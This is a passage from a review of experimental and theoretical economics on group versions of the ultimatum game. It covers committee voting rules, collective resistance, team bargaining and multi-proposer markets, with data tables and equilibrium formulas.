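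In some sessions, all the committee members came from one group. In others, two came from one group and one from the other. The researchers call the group with more seats the strong group and the other the weak group. The committee decided either by majority or unanimously, which makes four versions of the game. Sixteen separate sets of seven players played each version once.

A selfish proposer who needs only the strong group's votes can divide what he gives away among its three members or among all six people. Suppose he gives away a total of T in either case and keeps more for himself than anyone else gets. In the Fehr-Schmidt formula, a strong-group member's utility is higher when he leaves the weak group out, by

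(T/6) · (1 + a/6 − b).

In the original model b is below 1, so this is always positive. Giving money to the weak group makes it harder to win the strong group's votes, so the proposer should give it nothing. Feicht and colleagues predict that he should treat both groups equally if the responder he has to satisfy is envious enough, but their condition amounts to b ≥ 1 + a/6, which the original model rules out.

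This changes if a weak-group member can veto the division, because the proposer then has to satisfy her too. If he gives the other six players equal shares, then under the threshold for seven players he can keep at most (6+a)/(6+7a) of the sum. That is 54% if the most envious committee member has a = 1, and 29% if she has a = 4.

| Committee | Rule | Proposer keeps | Each strong-group member | Each weak-group member | Divisions refused |
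|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both groups | Unanimity | €27.06 | €12.44 | €11.88 | 0 of 16 |
| Both groups | Majority | €33.81 | €14.00 | €8.06 | 3 of 16 |
| Strong group only | Unanimity | €34.94 | €16.25 | €5.44 | 6 of 16 |
| Strong group only | Majority | €35.50 | €16.44 | €5.06 | 2 of 16 |

The weak group got nearly the same as the strong group only when its representative had a veto. A representative without a veto seems to have helped somewhat, though the evidence is weaker. When the weak group had no representative, the most common offer to its members was zero, as the model predicts, but the average was above 5 euros each, so some proposers gave more than they needed to.

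When the strong group held all three seats, proposers offered its members almost the same under either rule, although they needed three votes under unanimity and two under majority rule. Committees that had to be unanimous refused six of these 16 divisions, and committees that voted by majority refused two. The sample is too small to rule out chance, but these proposers, like those in the online experiment, may have underestimated the risk that one member would object.

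The refusals also had different causes. Under majority voting, the proposers whose divisions failed had tried to keep about half the money, while those who succeeded kept about a third. Under unanimity with only the strong group on the committee, the six failures had less in common. Two proposers had claimed more than 50 euros, three had given the weak group nothing, and two others had claimed little and treated both groups alike. Feicht and colleagues suggest that people disagreed about the proper division, so some refused because the weak group got too little and others because it got too much. The strong-group members gave up more than 10 euros each by refusing. This is one of the few signs that responders will give up money to object to how a proposer treats somebody else, though six failures are limited evidence.

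When both groups had a veto, nobody could ignore the weak group, and every proposed division was accepted. Proposers kept 27% on average, little enough that even a responder with a = 4 would accept if the groups got equal shares. The difference between six refusals and none is unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference between two or three refusals and none could be.

These proposers gave the other six people between 64% and 73% of the money, about twice the share that the online proposers offered to nine responders. The stakes were higher, but the format may also have mattered. Feicht and colleagues asked for an amount per person, so a proposer who offered 4 euros each would easily have seen how little that was, whereas the online proposers named one figure for the whole group.

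In further sessions, the proposer and the committee could chat for five minutes before the proposal. The committees then accepted every division, and proposers kept 16 to 24 euros on average, at least 11 euros less than without the chat. When both groups had a veto, all nine proposers chose the most equal division possible in whole euros, with 16 for themselves and 14 for everybody else.

The weak group gained from the chat only if one of its members took part. Otherwise, its members' average share rose by about a euro, which could be chance. In one conversation the strong group's members asked for 25 euros each, which left the weak group with nothing. The proposer objected that this was harsh on the others, but agreed after a responder threatened to refuse anything else. The chat sessions took place in Düsseldorf, 15 months after the other sessions in Nuremberg, so the participants may also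 have differed. But with the chat, no offers were refused in any of the four versions, and proposers kept at least 11 euros less. These effects are probably too large to come from the change of city alone.

### When refusing takes a contribution

A responder who votes no in these games risks losing her share, but voting itself is free. In *Fairness is What You Can Get Away With*, Gordon and Puurtinen (2025) designed the Collective Action Ultimatum Game, a version in which responders have to pay to resist. They ran it with 256 students in Jyväskylä, Finland, in fixed groups of one proposer and three responders.

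Groups played 20 rounds without knowing the number in advance. In each round the proposer divided 100 points and had to give each responder the same amount, at least 10 points. From the third round on, each responder could put up to 10 of her points into a shared pot. A larger pot made the proposer more likely to lose everything he had kept that round, up to a maximum chance of 95%. Responders could not see one another's contributions. They lost whatever they put in but kept the rest of their points, even if the proposer lost his.

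The researchers varied how large the pot had to be for responders to have a good chance of success. In the Easy condition, a small pot was enough, so one responder could contribute enough alone. In the Medium condition, the chance rose in proportion to the pot. In the Hard condition, responders were likely to succeed only if all three gave the maximum. The Impossible condition had no pot, which made it a dictator game with three recipients and a guaranteed minimum.

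The pot creates a free-rider problem. Blocking the proposer earns a responder no points in that round, so her only financial reason to contribute is that he might make better offers later, and those offers would benefit all three responders whether they paid or not. In the Medium condition, 30 points bought a 95% chance of blocking, so each point bought about 3 percentage points. A responder who cares only about her own money should contribute only if a successful block would eventually be worth more than about 32 points to her. If the three could make a binding agreement, the threshold would fall to about 11 points each, since every point spent would benefit all of them. Individual responders therefore have no financial reason to pay for blocks worth between 11 and 32 points to each of them, even though the group would gain.

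Envy would not make an inequity-averse responder the first to pay in the Medium condition either, although she might join in if she expected the others to pay. Suppose that the other two responders contribute nothing and the proposer is 60 points ahead of each responder, the largest lead the rules allow. In the Fehr-Schmidt formula, wiping out that lead is worth at most 20a to her, so raising the chance of doing so by 3 percentage points is worth about 0.6a. But contributing a point costs her 1 and puts her another point behind each of the other three players, which lowers her utility by about a. The total loss is larger than the gain for any value of a.

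| Condition | Groups | Mean offer to the group | Responders who contributed, per round | Mean contribution when they did | Rounds in which they blocked the proposer | Proposer's mean earnings | Responder's mean earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 20 | 65.8 | 28% | 3.8 | 120 of 360 | 22.5 | 19.9 |
| Medium | 12 | 62.6 | 26% | 7.3 | 51 of 216 | 32.2 | 18.6 |
| Hard | 16 | 52.4 | 27% | 8.2 | 5 of 288 | 48.0 | 14.8 |
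| Impossible | 16 | 51.2 | – | – | – | 50.1 | 16.6 |

An equal split would have given the three responders 75 points. Proposers came closest to this in the Easy condition, where their offers were significantly higher than in the Impossible condition. They raised these offers in the third round, as soon as they learned about the pot and before anybody had used it. Later blocks had no detectable effect on their offers. The proposers in Mexico City, by contrast, needed several rounds to discover that they could offer less.

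The effect of the pot may be smaller than it appears in the table. In the second round, before anyone knew about the pot, proposers offered 56 points in the Easy groups and 46 in the Impossible groups. That difference was not statistically significant, but subtracting it from the overall gap of about 15 points leaves about 5.

About a quarter of responders contributed in any given round, despite the incentive to leave it to the others, and this proportion was almost the same in all three conditions. Contributors in the Hard condition gave more than twice as much as those in the Easy condition, perhaps because they knew that a small contribution would be useless. The rates of resistance were similar partly because offers were better in the Easy condition, so responders there had less to object to. Among offers of 30 to 40 points, Gordon and Puurtinen found that responders tried to block 54%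 in the Easy condition, 50% in Medium and 40% in Hard. Responders in the Hard condition also came to tolerate lower offers as the game went on.

Proposers in the Hard condition offered about as much as those in the Impossible condition, but responders earned 1.8 points less per round because they spent points on blocks that almost always failed.

Unlike in an ordinary ultimatum game, responders keep their shares after a successful block, so blocking is closer to paying to punish the proposer than to rejecting an offer. Some responders tried to punish proposers who weren't greedy. In the Easy condition, responders contributed against 22% of the offers between 70 and 80 points, compared with 11% in Medium and 15% in Hard. A proposer who offers 75 keeps 25, the same as each responder gets, so taking his points away creates inequality. Some of these responders may have wanted more than an equal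 share, or enjoyed taking the proposer's points at little cost to themselves, like the spiteful players who refuse low offers without being fair themselves.

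## Teams that play as a single proposer or responder

The students in Mexico City voted without speaking to each other, and Elbittar and colleagues found that each voted much as a lone responder would. Families and company boards usually talk first and then give one answer. If players care only about money, deciding together should not change the offer. If teams bargain differently, deciding together must change what people want, how well they understand the game or what they expect from the other side.

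### Three people against three

Bornstein and Yaniv, in *Individual and Group Behavior in the Ultimatum Game* (1998), ran two experiments in Israel, each with 80 male students. In each, ten pairs of individuals and ten pairs of three-person teams played the game once. The proposing team had up to ten minutes to discuss face to face how to divide the sum. The responding team then discussed whether to accept. Teams could reach their decision however they liked. Each member earned as much per point as an individual did, so the sum to divide in the first experiment was about $17 for two individuals and $51 for two teams.

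In the second experiment, Bornstein and Yaniv hid people's choices from the experimenter too. Proposers put their offer in a sealed envelope, and a cashier who had no other contact with the players paid them.

| Experiment | Players | Mean offer | Even splits | Offers below 30% | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Individuals | 48.6% | 7 of 10 | 0 | 0 |
| First | Teams | 39.2% | 4 of 10 | 2 | 1 (an offer of 40%) |
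| Second (sealed envelopes) | Individuals | 43.6% | 5 of 10 | 1 | 1 (an offer of 20%) |
| Second (sealed envelopes) | Teams | 33.4% | 2 of 10 | 4 | 0 |

Teams offered about ten percentage points less than individuals in both experiments. With sealed envelopes the difference was significant only in a one-sided test, but the two experiments together give strong evidence of a difference (p < 0.01). Counting refusals as zero, the lower offers also earned proposing teams more, an average of 61% of the sum compared with 50% for individual proposers.

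Bornstein and Yaniv set out three hypotheses in advance. Teams might be more competitive than individuals, as psychologists had found in other games, and so offer less and refuse more often. They might be more rational, meaning closer to the self-interested prediction, and so offer less but refuse no more often. Or they might judge more accurately what counts as a reasonable offer, because three people can average their guesses, and so offer the same as individuals on average but meet fewer refusals.

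Teams' lower offers and the wider spread of those offers both count against the averaging hypothesis. Averaging three independent guesses should cut the variance of offers to a third, but team offers varied more than individual ones in both experiments. The standard deviations were about 10 points for teams and 6 for individuals in one experiment, and about 12 and 11 in the other. Bornstein and Yaniv concluded that teams are more rational than individuals because they offered less without being rejected more often.

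Teams were "more rational" only in a relative sense, since the self-interested prediction is an offer of one point and no team offered less than 20%. But a proposer has to allow for refusals. In the population that Fehr and Schmidt calibrated, a selfish proposer does best by offering a third, which is almost exactly the average team offer in the experiment with envelopes.

### Whether teams also accept less

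The claim that teams accept smaller offers than individuals do is based on very few decisions. Teams received six offers below 30% and accepted them all, while the only individual who received one refused it. If one of these seven offers were refused at random, there would be a one-in-seven chance that it was the individual's. Even if individuals refused a quarter of such offers, six in a row would all be accepted 18% of the time.

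Later experiments do not show that teams accept offers more readily than individuals. In *Effects of a Management–Labor Context and Team Play on Ultimatum Game Outcomes* (Arkes, Kagel and Mezhvinsky, 2017), individuals and two-person teams played with either neutral labels or the labels "management" and "labor". With the business labels, individual proposers offered less at higher stakes, and individual responders accepted about as often as with neutral labels. For teams, the labels did not significantly change offers, but acceptance rates at higher stakes were significantly lower.

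In *Joint Decision-Making and Punishment in the Repeated Ultimatum Game* (Ghorab, 2024), 40 people played as responders for 20 rounds alone, 20 in pairs that chatted online, and 20 more alone. Participants were told the proposer was a person, but it was an algorithm that reacted to refusals. Pairs drew higher offers than individuals, which Ghorab interprets as a sign that they demanded more, but they did not earn more. Refusing in a repeated game can bring better offers later, so this does not directly contradict a result from a single-round game. Pairs also always played after 20 solo rounds, so some of their tougher bargaining may have come from practice.

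The power-to-take game allows a more direct comparison. One side decides how much of the other's money to take, and the other side can destroy some or all of that money before it is taken. *Are Groups more Rational than Individuals?*, a review by Kugler, Kausel and Kocher (2012), describes a 2006 experiment by Bosman, Hennig-Schmidt and van Winden that found no difference between teams and individuals. The evidence that teams offer less is therefore stronger than the evidence that they are willing to accept less.

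### Why teams offer less

In a similar experiment published in 1997, Robert and Carnevale studied only proposers. According to Kugler and colleagues, teams again offered less than individuals. The offer that the most competitive member had made when playing alone best predicted the team's offer. When members later played alone again, their offers remained lower.

One possible explanation for such results is that team members are persuaded by the better argument. Teams do better than individuals on problems where everybody recognises the right answer once somebody says it, and "they should accept anything, so let's offer little" might be an argument of this kind. Two individuals in Israel offered more than half, which is hard to justify strategically, and no team did. But teams do not always understand a new game better from the start. Kugler and colleagues describe a guessing game in which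 players try to name a number close to two thirds of the average guess. Teams and individuals chose similar numbers in the first round, and teams did better only after they had seen results. Bornstein and Yaniv's participants played only once, so they had no earlier results to learn from.

In the dictator game the recipient cannot reject, so there is no strategic reason to give. In *Group Polarization in the Team Dictator Game reconsidered*, Luhan, Kocher and Sutter (2006) gave 90 students in Innsbruck five euros each to divide with a recipient. The students decided first alone, then in teams of three that had to agree by anonymous chat, and then alone again. They gave an average of 19% of the money at first, 11% in teams and 13% when alone again. The eight-point drop in teams is nearly as large as the drop in the ultimatum game, so teams may offer less mostly because they are more selfish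 and only partly because they are better strategists. The experiments differ too much to measure precisely how much each cause contributes.

The chat records support this. In 22 of the 30 teams somebody argued for keeping more, while only four teams mentioned that a certain gift would be "rational". People brought up fairness in 17 teams. In 11 of these they used it to justify giving less, for example by arguing that the recipients would not have shared fairly either, and those teams gave 10% on average. In the other six they used it to argue for giving more, and those teams gave 14% on average.

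Luhan and colleagues also tested whether the most selfish member sets the result. They used students' first decisions to form teams with one of the least generous students, one from the middle and one of the most generous. In a regression, only the least generous member's first gift had a significant effect on the team's gift, and each extra euro that member first gave went with about one extra euro from the team. This agrees with Robert and Carnevale, but the regression explains only 8% of the variation between teams. A third of all the students had given nothing at first, so many of the least generous members probably started at zero, which leaves little variation to learn from. The least generous member also did not simply get their way, since 18 of the 30 teams gave something.

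A third explanation is diffusion of responsibility, meaning that people act more selfishly when they share the blame for a decision or when nobody can trace it to them. This effect should disappear once people decide alone again, but in Innsbruck it persisted. Almost all students whose team had given less than they had first given alone reduced their own gift afterwards, while those whose team had given the same or more did not change systematically. This pattern looks more like students learning from their teammates that a small gift is acceptable. However, no comparison group made three decisions alone, so gifts might have fallen with repetition anyway.

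Better evidence for diffusion of responsibility comes from the conditions under which teams are no less generous than individuals. In 1997 Cason and Mui found that two-person teams gave slightly more than individuals in a dictator game (27.6% compared with 26.1%) and that the more generous member drove the team's decision. Kugler and colleagues point out that these teams were smaller and talked face to face, and that the experimenters called them to the front of the room, so members were less anonymous. They also describe an experiment in which teams playing an employer set lower wages than individuals when they communicated by computer, but not when they met in person. Bornstein and Yaniv's teams met in person and still offered less than individuals, so teams can be less generous even without anonymity among their members.

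A team member also has more people to compare himself with, which could lower offers without any discussion. In the Fehr-Schmidt formula, a member of a three-person responding team is level with her two teammates and behind three proposers. Her utility from an offer of s, as a fraction of the sum, is s − (3/5) · a(1−2s), so she accepts when

s ≥ 3a/(5+6a).

A responder with a = 1 would accept as little as 27% in a team, compared with 33% alone. Proposers would also be less generous, because guilt would lead them to offer half only if b exceeded five sixths, instead of one half. The formula predicts lower offers and lower demands, as Bornstein and Yaniv reported. But in the Mexico City game, which had the same payoffs, responders were no more willing to accept in groups than alone. Groups were estimated to refuse more often, but the differences were not significant. Either people do not count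 teammates they cannot see, or the effect in Israel came from the discussion.

### Guessing how the other team decides

Bornstein and Yaniv also suggested that proposing teams might expect the responding team to decide by majority. The proposers would then need to satisfy only the two least demanding of its three members. When refusals are rare, as they were in Israel, the calculation for majority voting implies that a proposer should offer less to three voters than to one.

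Messick, Moore and Bazerman (1997), in *Ultimatum Bargaining with a Group*, found that individual proposers' offers to a committee of five did not depend detectably on whether one member or all five had to accept. When they made the rule and its implications more obvious, offers still differed from those that would have earned the most. From a third experiment, they concluded that people overlook what a group's rule implies and have difficulty judging accurately what others think.

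The proposers in Mexico City adjusted better to the voting rule, though some did so only gradually. After two practice rounds, those who needed all three votes offered nearly four points more than two-player proposers from the start, while those who needed only one vote lowered their offers by about three quarters of a point per round. People may therefore need experience to understand the rule. Bornstein and Yaniv's teams had none, although three people discussing the problem might see the rule's implications sooner than one person would.

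The Mexico City results also make the majority explanation less likely, because proposers who knew that the responders would decide by majority offered no less on average than proposers in the two-player game. Kugler and colleagues list this experiment among those in which groups offered less, but offers were lower only when one acceptance was enough.

A better test would have teams make offers to individuals. If teams offer less because they expect a vote, they should offer as much as individuals do when there is only one responder. Kugler and colleagues describe this kind of comparison in the trust game, where one side sends money that the experimenter triples and the other side decides how much to return. Teams sent less than individuals, but the amount sent did not differ significantly depending on whether the recipient was a team or an individual. The evidence from the prisoner's dilemma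 is mixed. One study found the most competitive play when teams faced teams, while another found that players did not react to whether their opponent was a team.

### Offers from one proposer or from three

El Zein, Seikus and colleagues (2020), in *Punishing the individual or the group for norm violation*, asked whether people behave worse in a group because they expect to escape punishment, and whether they do escape it. In London, 150 participants played an ultimatum game over 10 points and a dictator game in which an onlooker could pay to punish the proposer. In some rounds a single proposer made the offer, and in others the offer was the average of the amounts named by three proposers. If the responder accepted an average offer of 4, each of the three proposers kept 6, and if she refused, everyone got nothing.

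El Zein and colleagues found that participants offered slightly less when they were one of three proposers than when they were alone (p = 0.025). The difference was already present the first time they played each way. The proposers never talked, so they could not have persuaded one another to offer less. They could not free-ride either, because all three kept the same amount and faced the same risk of rejection. This makes diffusion of responsibility a natural explanation, though the researchers say that their design cannot establish it.

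The Fehr-Schmidt formula also predicts lower offers here, since two of the three people a proposer compares himself with now receive the same payoff as he does. Guilt would no longer be enough to make anybody give half, so the most generous proposers should reduce their offers the most. But when El Zein and colleagues sorted participants by how much they offered in one game and looked at their offers in the other, only those who made low offers gave less in a group. The more generous half gave about the same.

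Responders refused offers from three proposers about as often as offers from one (p = 0.7), and onlookers did not treat groups more leniently either. The formula predicts this for responders. A responder who gets 3 points while each of three proposers keeps 7 is four points behind each of them, so the average gap is the same as with a single proposer. El Zein and colleagues suggest that any leniency due to shared blame may have been offset because refusing a group's offer is a more powerful punishment. It takes money from three people, while the responder gives up no more than when refusing a single proposer.

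Responders took longer to answer a group than an individual, even when the offer was 0 or 1 and no member of the group could have offered much. El Zein and colleagues interpreted the delay as hesitation about punishing a group. Thinking about three people could also take longer than thinking about one.

A computer generated the offers that participants judged, which ranged from 0 to 5. When a participant proposed as part of a group, the computer also made up the other two members' contributions. Participants met briefly before going to separate cubicles, so that they would believe they were playing with each other. Using a computer let the researchers show everyone the same offers, but anyone who suspected the truth had less reason to care whether one person or three had made an offer, which would make a real difference harder to detect. The computer also refused or punished offers of 0 to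 4 half the time regardless of their size, so proposers could not learn how real people respond to groups.

El Zein and colleagues then reanalysed an earlier experiment with real groups of four, in which players paid into a common fund and could afterwards pay to fine one another. The more players contributed less than half the maximum, the less likely anybody was to punish (p = 0.02). These players had each decided separately and could be fined individually, whereas a responder to a joint offer can only punish all three proposers or none.

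## Many proposers and many responders at once: the equilibrium offers

A responder who gets a joint offer from a team can only accept or refuse it, but in a job market she can also go to another proposer, where she may have to compete with other responders. Krakovská, Hanel and Broom (2025), in *Fairness in the multi-proposer-multi-responder ultimatum game*, the published version of their 2024 preprint, analyse a game with K proposers and L responders. Each proposer has his own sum to divide. The responders see all the offers, and then each simultaneously picks one proposer or none. A lottery decides between responders who pick the same proposer, and a proposer whom nobody picks earns nothing.

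Krakovská and colleagues compare the proposers to employers with one vacancy each and the responders to job seekers. All the players care only about their own money. When only one side has competition, such players end up with offers near zero or near 100%, but with at least two players on each side the equilibrium offers lie in between. (Simulated groups that make and judge a joint offer are a different game, because nobody in them can go elsewhere.)

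### Two proposers and two responders

When selfish players play two separate two-player games, both proposers offer nothing in equilibrium. If each responder can choose between the two proposers, the equilibrium offer rises from zero to half.

The responders' choice comes first in the calculation, because proposers have to predict it. Call the lower offer s₁ and the higher one s₂, and let q be the probability that the other responder picks the lower one. A responder who picks the lower offer herself then earns s₁(1 − q/2) on average, and one who picks the higher offer earns s₂(1 + q)/2. These are equal when

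q = (2s₁ − s₂) / (s₁ + s₂).

With offers of 40% and 50%, q is one third. If each responder picks the lower offer a third of the time, either offer gives the other responder 33.3% on average, so neither can gain by switching. If the higher offer is more than double the lower one, both responders pick it, because even half a chance of getting it is worth more than the lower offer for certain.

There are other equilibria when the offers are closer than that. If one responder takes 40% and the other takes 50%, the first has no reason to switch, since an even chance of 50% is worth only 25%. But strangers who choose at the same moment cannot agree on who takes which offer. Krakovská and colleagues therefore look for an evolutionarily stable strategy, one that no rare alternative can displace once it is common in a population. Suppose everybody picks the lower offer a third of the time, and a few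 newcomers always pick the higher one. Against ordinary players, the newcomers earn 33.3%, the same as ordinary players earn against each other. But when two newcomers meet, they earn 25% each, while an ordinary player who meets a newcomer earns 30%, so the newcomers die out. Newcomers who always pick the lower offer die out for the same reason.

Krakovská and colleagues prove that the mixed strategy is the only evolutionarily stable one. A population in which a third of the responders always take the lower offer and the others always take the higher one produces the same choices on average, so individuals don't have to randomize.

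If both proposers offer the same share, each has a 75% chance that at least one responder picks him. Suppose both offer 40% and one raises his offer by a point. His chance of being picked rises by about 1.9 percentage points, which is worth 1.1% of the sum to him because he keeps 60%. He pays the extra point three times out of four, so it costs him 0.75% on average, and he gains overall. If both offer 60%, raising by a point is worth only 0.5% and still costs 0.75%, so he would do better to offer less. At 50%, the gain and the cost are equal.

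The general best reply to a rival who offers s is

(s² + 4s) / (5s + 2),

which always lies between the rival's offer and one half. It is 28% against an offer of 20%, and 64% against an offer of 80%. The nine bidders in the four-country market had no such reason to stop. There, five cents more won the object for certain, whereas here a slightly better offer attracts only slightly more visits, because responders know that it will attract other responders too.

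When both proposers offer half, the two responders pick different proposers half the time, and all four players get 50% of a sum. The other half of the time, both responders pick the same proposer, so one responder and the other proposer get nothing. Each player therefore earns 37.5% of a sum on average, and a quarter of the money goes to nobody.

Both proposers could also offer zero in equilibrium, but only if the responders accept offers of zero and always go to different proposers. Krakovská and colleagues set this case aside as degenerate.

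### Why coordination would hurt the responders

Responders who could talk beforehand would end up worse off if they agreed to avoid collisions by visiting different proposers whatever the offers are. For any given pair of offers, this agreement earns them the most they can get, because they collect both offers every time. But each proposer can then count on a visitor and has no reason to offer anything. In the new equilibrium both proposers offer zero, and the responders earn nothing instead of 37.5%.

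Such an agreement is hard to keep when the offers are very unequal. If one proposer offers 10% and the other 50%, the responder assigned to the 10% would rather take an even chance of the 50%. It is more realistic to suppose that the responders split up only when neither would want to break the agreement, which means the higher offer must be less than double the lower one. A proposer then keeps his visitor by offering slightly more than half of what his rival does. If the rival offers 50%, he can offer 26%, the rival can then go down to 14%, and so on, so offers still fall towards zero under this weaker agreement.

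Responders need proposers to fear ending up alone. In the two-player game, the responder's threat is to refuse, which a selfish responder would never do. Here she threatens a proposer by choosing what is best for her, and the threat disappears once she promises to come to him anyway. Responders might do much better if they could also agree to refuse low offers together, like committees that vote on a shared offer, but the coordination that Krakovská and colleagues consider doesn't include joint refusals.

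### Bargaining in turns

In a 2022 model by Li, Cui and Kendall, shares also tend towards an even split when two buyers and two sellers bargain in turns and discount delayed money equally. As Krakovská and colleagues describe it, the players on one side each choose a partner and make an offer. A pair that agrees leaves with its shares, and a player who refuses remains available to others. If anyone is still without a deal at the end of the round, the other side makes the offers in the next one.

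The reason is easiest to see in a game with only two players, who take turns making offers. Ariel Rubinstein solved this game in 1982. If a dollar in the next round is worth δ dollars now, the first proposer offers just enough that the responder accepts instead of waiting for her own turn, and he keeps a share of 1/(1+δ). His share is 53% when δ = 0.9 and approaches half as δ approaches 1.

So the two models lead to similar offers for different reasons. In sequential bargaining, refusing is valuable because the responder makes the next offer. In the one-shot game, a responder who refuses every offer earns nothing, and the responders' bargaining power comes entirely from the presence of the other proposer. Players who bargain in turns lose money only through delay, so each can earn nearly half when delay costs little, compared with 37.5% in the one-shot game.

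Which model is more realistic depends on whether people have time to try again. A job seeker who loses out on Monday can usually apply elsewhere on Tuesday, but the best vacancies may have gone by then.

### More players on either side

With more responders, the better offers attract more of them, and each responder becomes more willing to choose a lower offer. If L responders all choose the same proposer, each gets his offer with probability 1/L, so they will all choose him only if he offers at least L times as much as any other proposer.

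For any set of offers that are not all zero, Krakovská and colleagues prove that exactly one mixed strategy is evolutionarily stable. They then show that, if responders use it, the only equilibrium apart from the degenerate one is for every proposer to offer

s* = L(K−1)ᴸ / [Kᴸ⁺¹ − (K−1)ᴸ⁻¹ · ((K−1)K + L)].

For two proposers and two responders this is 2/(8 − 4), or one half. With two proposers and three responders it is 3/(16 − 5) = 3/11, and with three proposers and two responders it is 8/(27 − 16) = 8/11. Krakovská and colleagues derive the formula for at least two players on each side, but it also gives the right answers for one-sided competition: 100% for a single responder with several proposers, and zero for a single proposer with several responders.

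Each responder picks a given proposer with probability 1/K, so the chance that at least one responder picks him is 1 − (1 − 1/K)ᴸ. His average earnings are this chance times the share he keeps. Each responder's average earnings are the total of the offers paid, divided by L.

| Proposers | Responders | Equilibrium offer | Proposer's average earnings | Responder's average earnings | Sums that nobody divides |
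|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 50.0% | 37.5% | 37.5% | 25.0% |
| 2 | 3 | 27.3% | 63.6% | 15.9% | 12.5% |
| 2 | 4 | 15.4% | 79.3% | 7.2% | 6.3% |
| 3 | 2 | 72.7% | 15.2% | 60.6% | 44.4% |
| 4 | 2 | 81.8% | 8.0% | 71.6% | 56.3% |
| 3 | 3 | 53.3% | 32.8% | 37.5% | 29.6% |
| 4 | 4 | 54.7% | 30.9% | 37.4% | 31.6% |

Adding one person to a market with two proposers and two responders changes the equilibrium offer a lot. A third responder cuts it from 50% to 27%, and a third proposer raises it to 73%. The model does not treat the two sides symmetrically, even though these two offers add up to 100%. The offer is 15% with four responders and two proposers, and 82% with four proposers and two responders. When the two sides are equal in number, the offer rises above 50% as the market grows.

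Krakovská and colleagues checked the formula with simulated populations. They started with 420 proposers making random offers. In each of 1,000 rounds, the proposers played in groups of two to four, and the worst-earning 10% copied the best-earning 10% with small errors. For every set of offers, 420 responders developed their strategy through 100 rounds of the same kind of copying. In all nine combinations of two to four players per side, average offers ended up within about one percentage point of the formula's predictions.

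This is a good check on the mathematics, and it shows that the players need not be able to solve the game themselves, but it tells us little about people. Krakovská and colleagues left out strategies that included refusals because these would have died out early, so the simulated responders had no minimum acceptable offer. A whole population of responders also adapted to each set of offers before the proposers earned anything.

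### Large markets

Krakovská and colleagues also let both sides grow without limit while keeping the ratio of proposers to responders, c, fixed. This makes the formula much simpler, and it can be derived directly.

Let x be the average number of responders who pick a given proposer. If everybody chooses independently in a very large market, the chance that nobody picks him is e⁻ˣ. Let U be what a responder can expect to earn elsewhere, which a single proposer is too small to affect. Responders keep choosing him until he is no better than the alternatives. At that point his visitors expect to receive xU between them, which must equal what he expects to pay out, s(1 − e⁻ˣ). His own earnings are therefore

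(1 − s)(1 − e⁻ˣ) = 1 − e⁻ˣ − xU.

He can choose x by adjusting his offer. An extra visitor helps him only if nobody else would have come, which happens with probability e⁻ˣ, and attracting her costs him U. He does best where the two are equal, so U = e⁻ˣ. When all proposers offer the same, x is the number of responders per proposer, 1/c. A responder's average earnings are then e^(−1/c), and the offer is

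s = 1 / [c(e^(1/c) − 1)].

In equilibrium, a responder's expected earnings, as a share of one pie, equal the probability that her proposer would otherwise have had no visitor. Her presence adds the same amount, on average, to the total money paid out.

With equal numbers on both sides, c = 1, the offer is 58.2%. A responder earns 36.8% on average and a proposer 26.4%, and the remaining 36.8% of the money goes to nobody. Krakovská and colleagues reason that if responders earn more, people who can choose their role will stop being proposers until both roles earn the same. This happens at c = 0.872, or about 87 proposers for every 100 responders. Both roles then earn 31.8%, and the offer is 53.4%.

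### Sellers and buyers in the laboratory

Economists who study shopping and job search had solved nearly the same game much earlier. *Pricing and Matching with Frictions* (Burdett, Shi and Wright, 2001) models a market in which sellers post prices and then buyers, who each want one unit, choose a seller. In the symmetric equilibrium, similar sellers charge the same price and buyers choose among them at random, so some sellers get more buyers than they can serve and others too few. A seller with one unit that costs him nothing corresponds to a proposer, and the part of the unit's value that the buyer keeps corresponds to the offer. The paper also solves the game for any number of buyers and sellers and considers the limit as both grow. Krakovská and colleagues present the game as a new extension of the ultimatum game and do not cite this paper.

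Because of this overlap, a laboratory test already exists. In *Pricing in Competitive Search Markets*, Anbarci and Feltovich (2018) had 206 people at Monash University play as buyers and sellers. Two sellers each had one unit, worth 20 Australian dollars to a buyer and nothing to the seller, and two or three buyers each chose a seller. Participants kept the same role but were matched anonymously with new partners each round. In 20 of the 40 rounds, all buyers saw both prices before choosing, as in the model. In the other 20, one buyer chose without seeing them.

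The table shows prices as offers, using the rounds in which everyone saw the prices. For example, a price of $9.69 leaves the buyer 52% of the $20.

| Market | Predicted offer | Average offer, all rounds | Average offer, last five rounds | Equilibrium offer given how buyers really chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 sellers, 2 buyers | 50% | 52% | 51% | 41% |
| 2 sellers, 3 buyers | 27% | 41% | 35% | 20% |

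The result with two buyers fits the theory, but half is also the fair split, so fair-minded sellers could have set the same price. Three buyers give a better test, because the equilibrium offer is far below half. Offers fell, but only to 41%, and they were still well above the prediction at the end. In a follow-up with new participants and 50 rounds, offers averaged 40%, 37% and 30% in the three sessions where all three buyers saw the prices.

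Buyers also reacted less to price differences than the theory predicts. Anbarci and Feltovich estimate that, when everyone saw the prices, buyers' choices shifted towards the cheaper seller by about 70% as much as predicted. Selfish sellers would exploit this by charging more, which is why the offers in the last column are lower than the predicted ones. The actual sellers offered buyers considerably more than the last column shows. With two buyers, therefore, offers match the theory partly because buyers' weak reaction to prices and sellers' generosity offset each other.

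Some of the generosity may have been caution. Sellers who chose safer options in a separate lottery task charged lower prices, perhaps because a low price raises the chance of a sale. Fairness seems to have played a part too. After the last round, participants said what price they would consider fair, and sellers who named a lower price had charged less. Buyers who named a lower price had been quicker to choose the cheaper seller.

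The rounds with a buyer who could not see the prices give stronger evidence that fairness mattered. A blind buyer gives sellers less reason to keep prices low. But each remaining buyer has one fewer rival for the cheaper unit and so should react more strongly to prices. In theory the first effect is larger with two buyers and the second with three, so hiding the prices from one of three buyers should have lowered prices from $14.55 to $13.33. Instead they rose from $11.86 to $13.19. Participants in both markets also named higher fair prices for the rounds with a blind buyer. Anbarci and Feltovich think that ideas of a fair price outweighed the competitive pressure, but they asked about fair prices only at the end, so the answers could have reflected what participants had seen.

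Helland, Moen and Preugschat ran similar markets in Norway and Germany and obtained results closer to the theory. Anbarci and Feltovich replicated their own result in the follow-up and could not explain the difference. Neither experiment let buyers refuse every offer, which is the defining choice of the ultimatum game. Buyers in Melbourne had to go to one of the two sellers, so we don't know whether a responder who faces two stingy proposers would refuse both.

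### Whether 32% or 37% is what people consider fair

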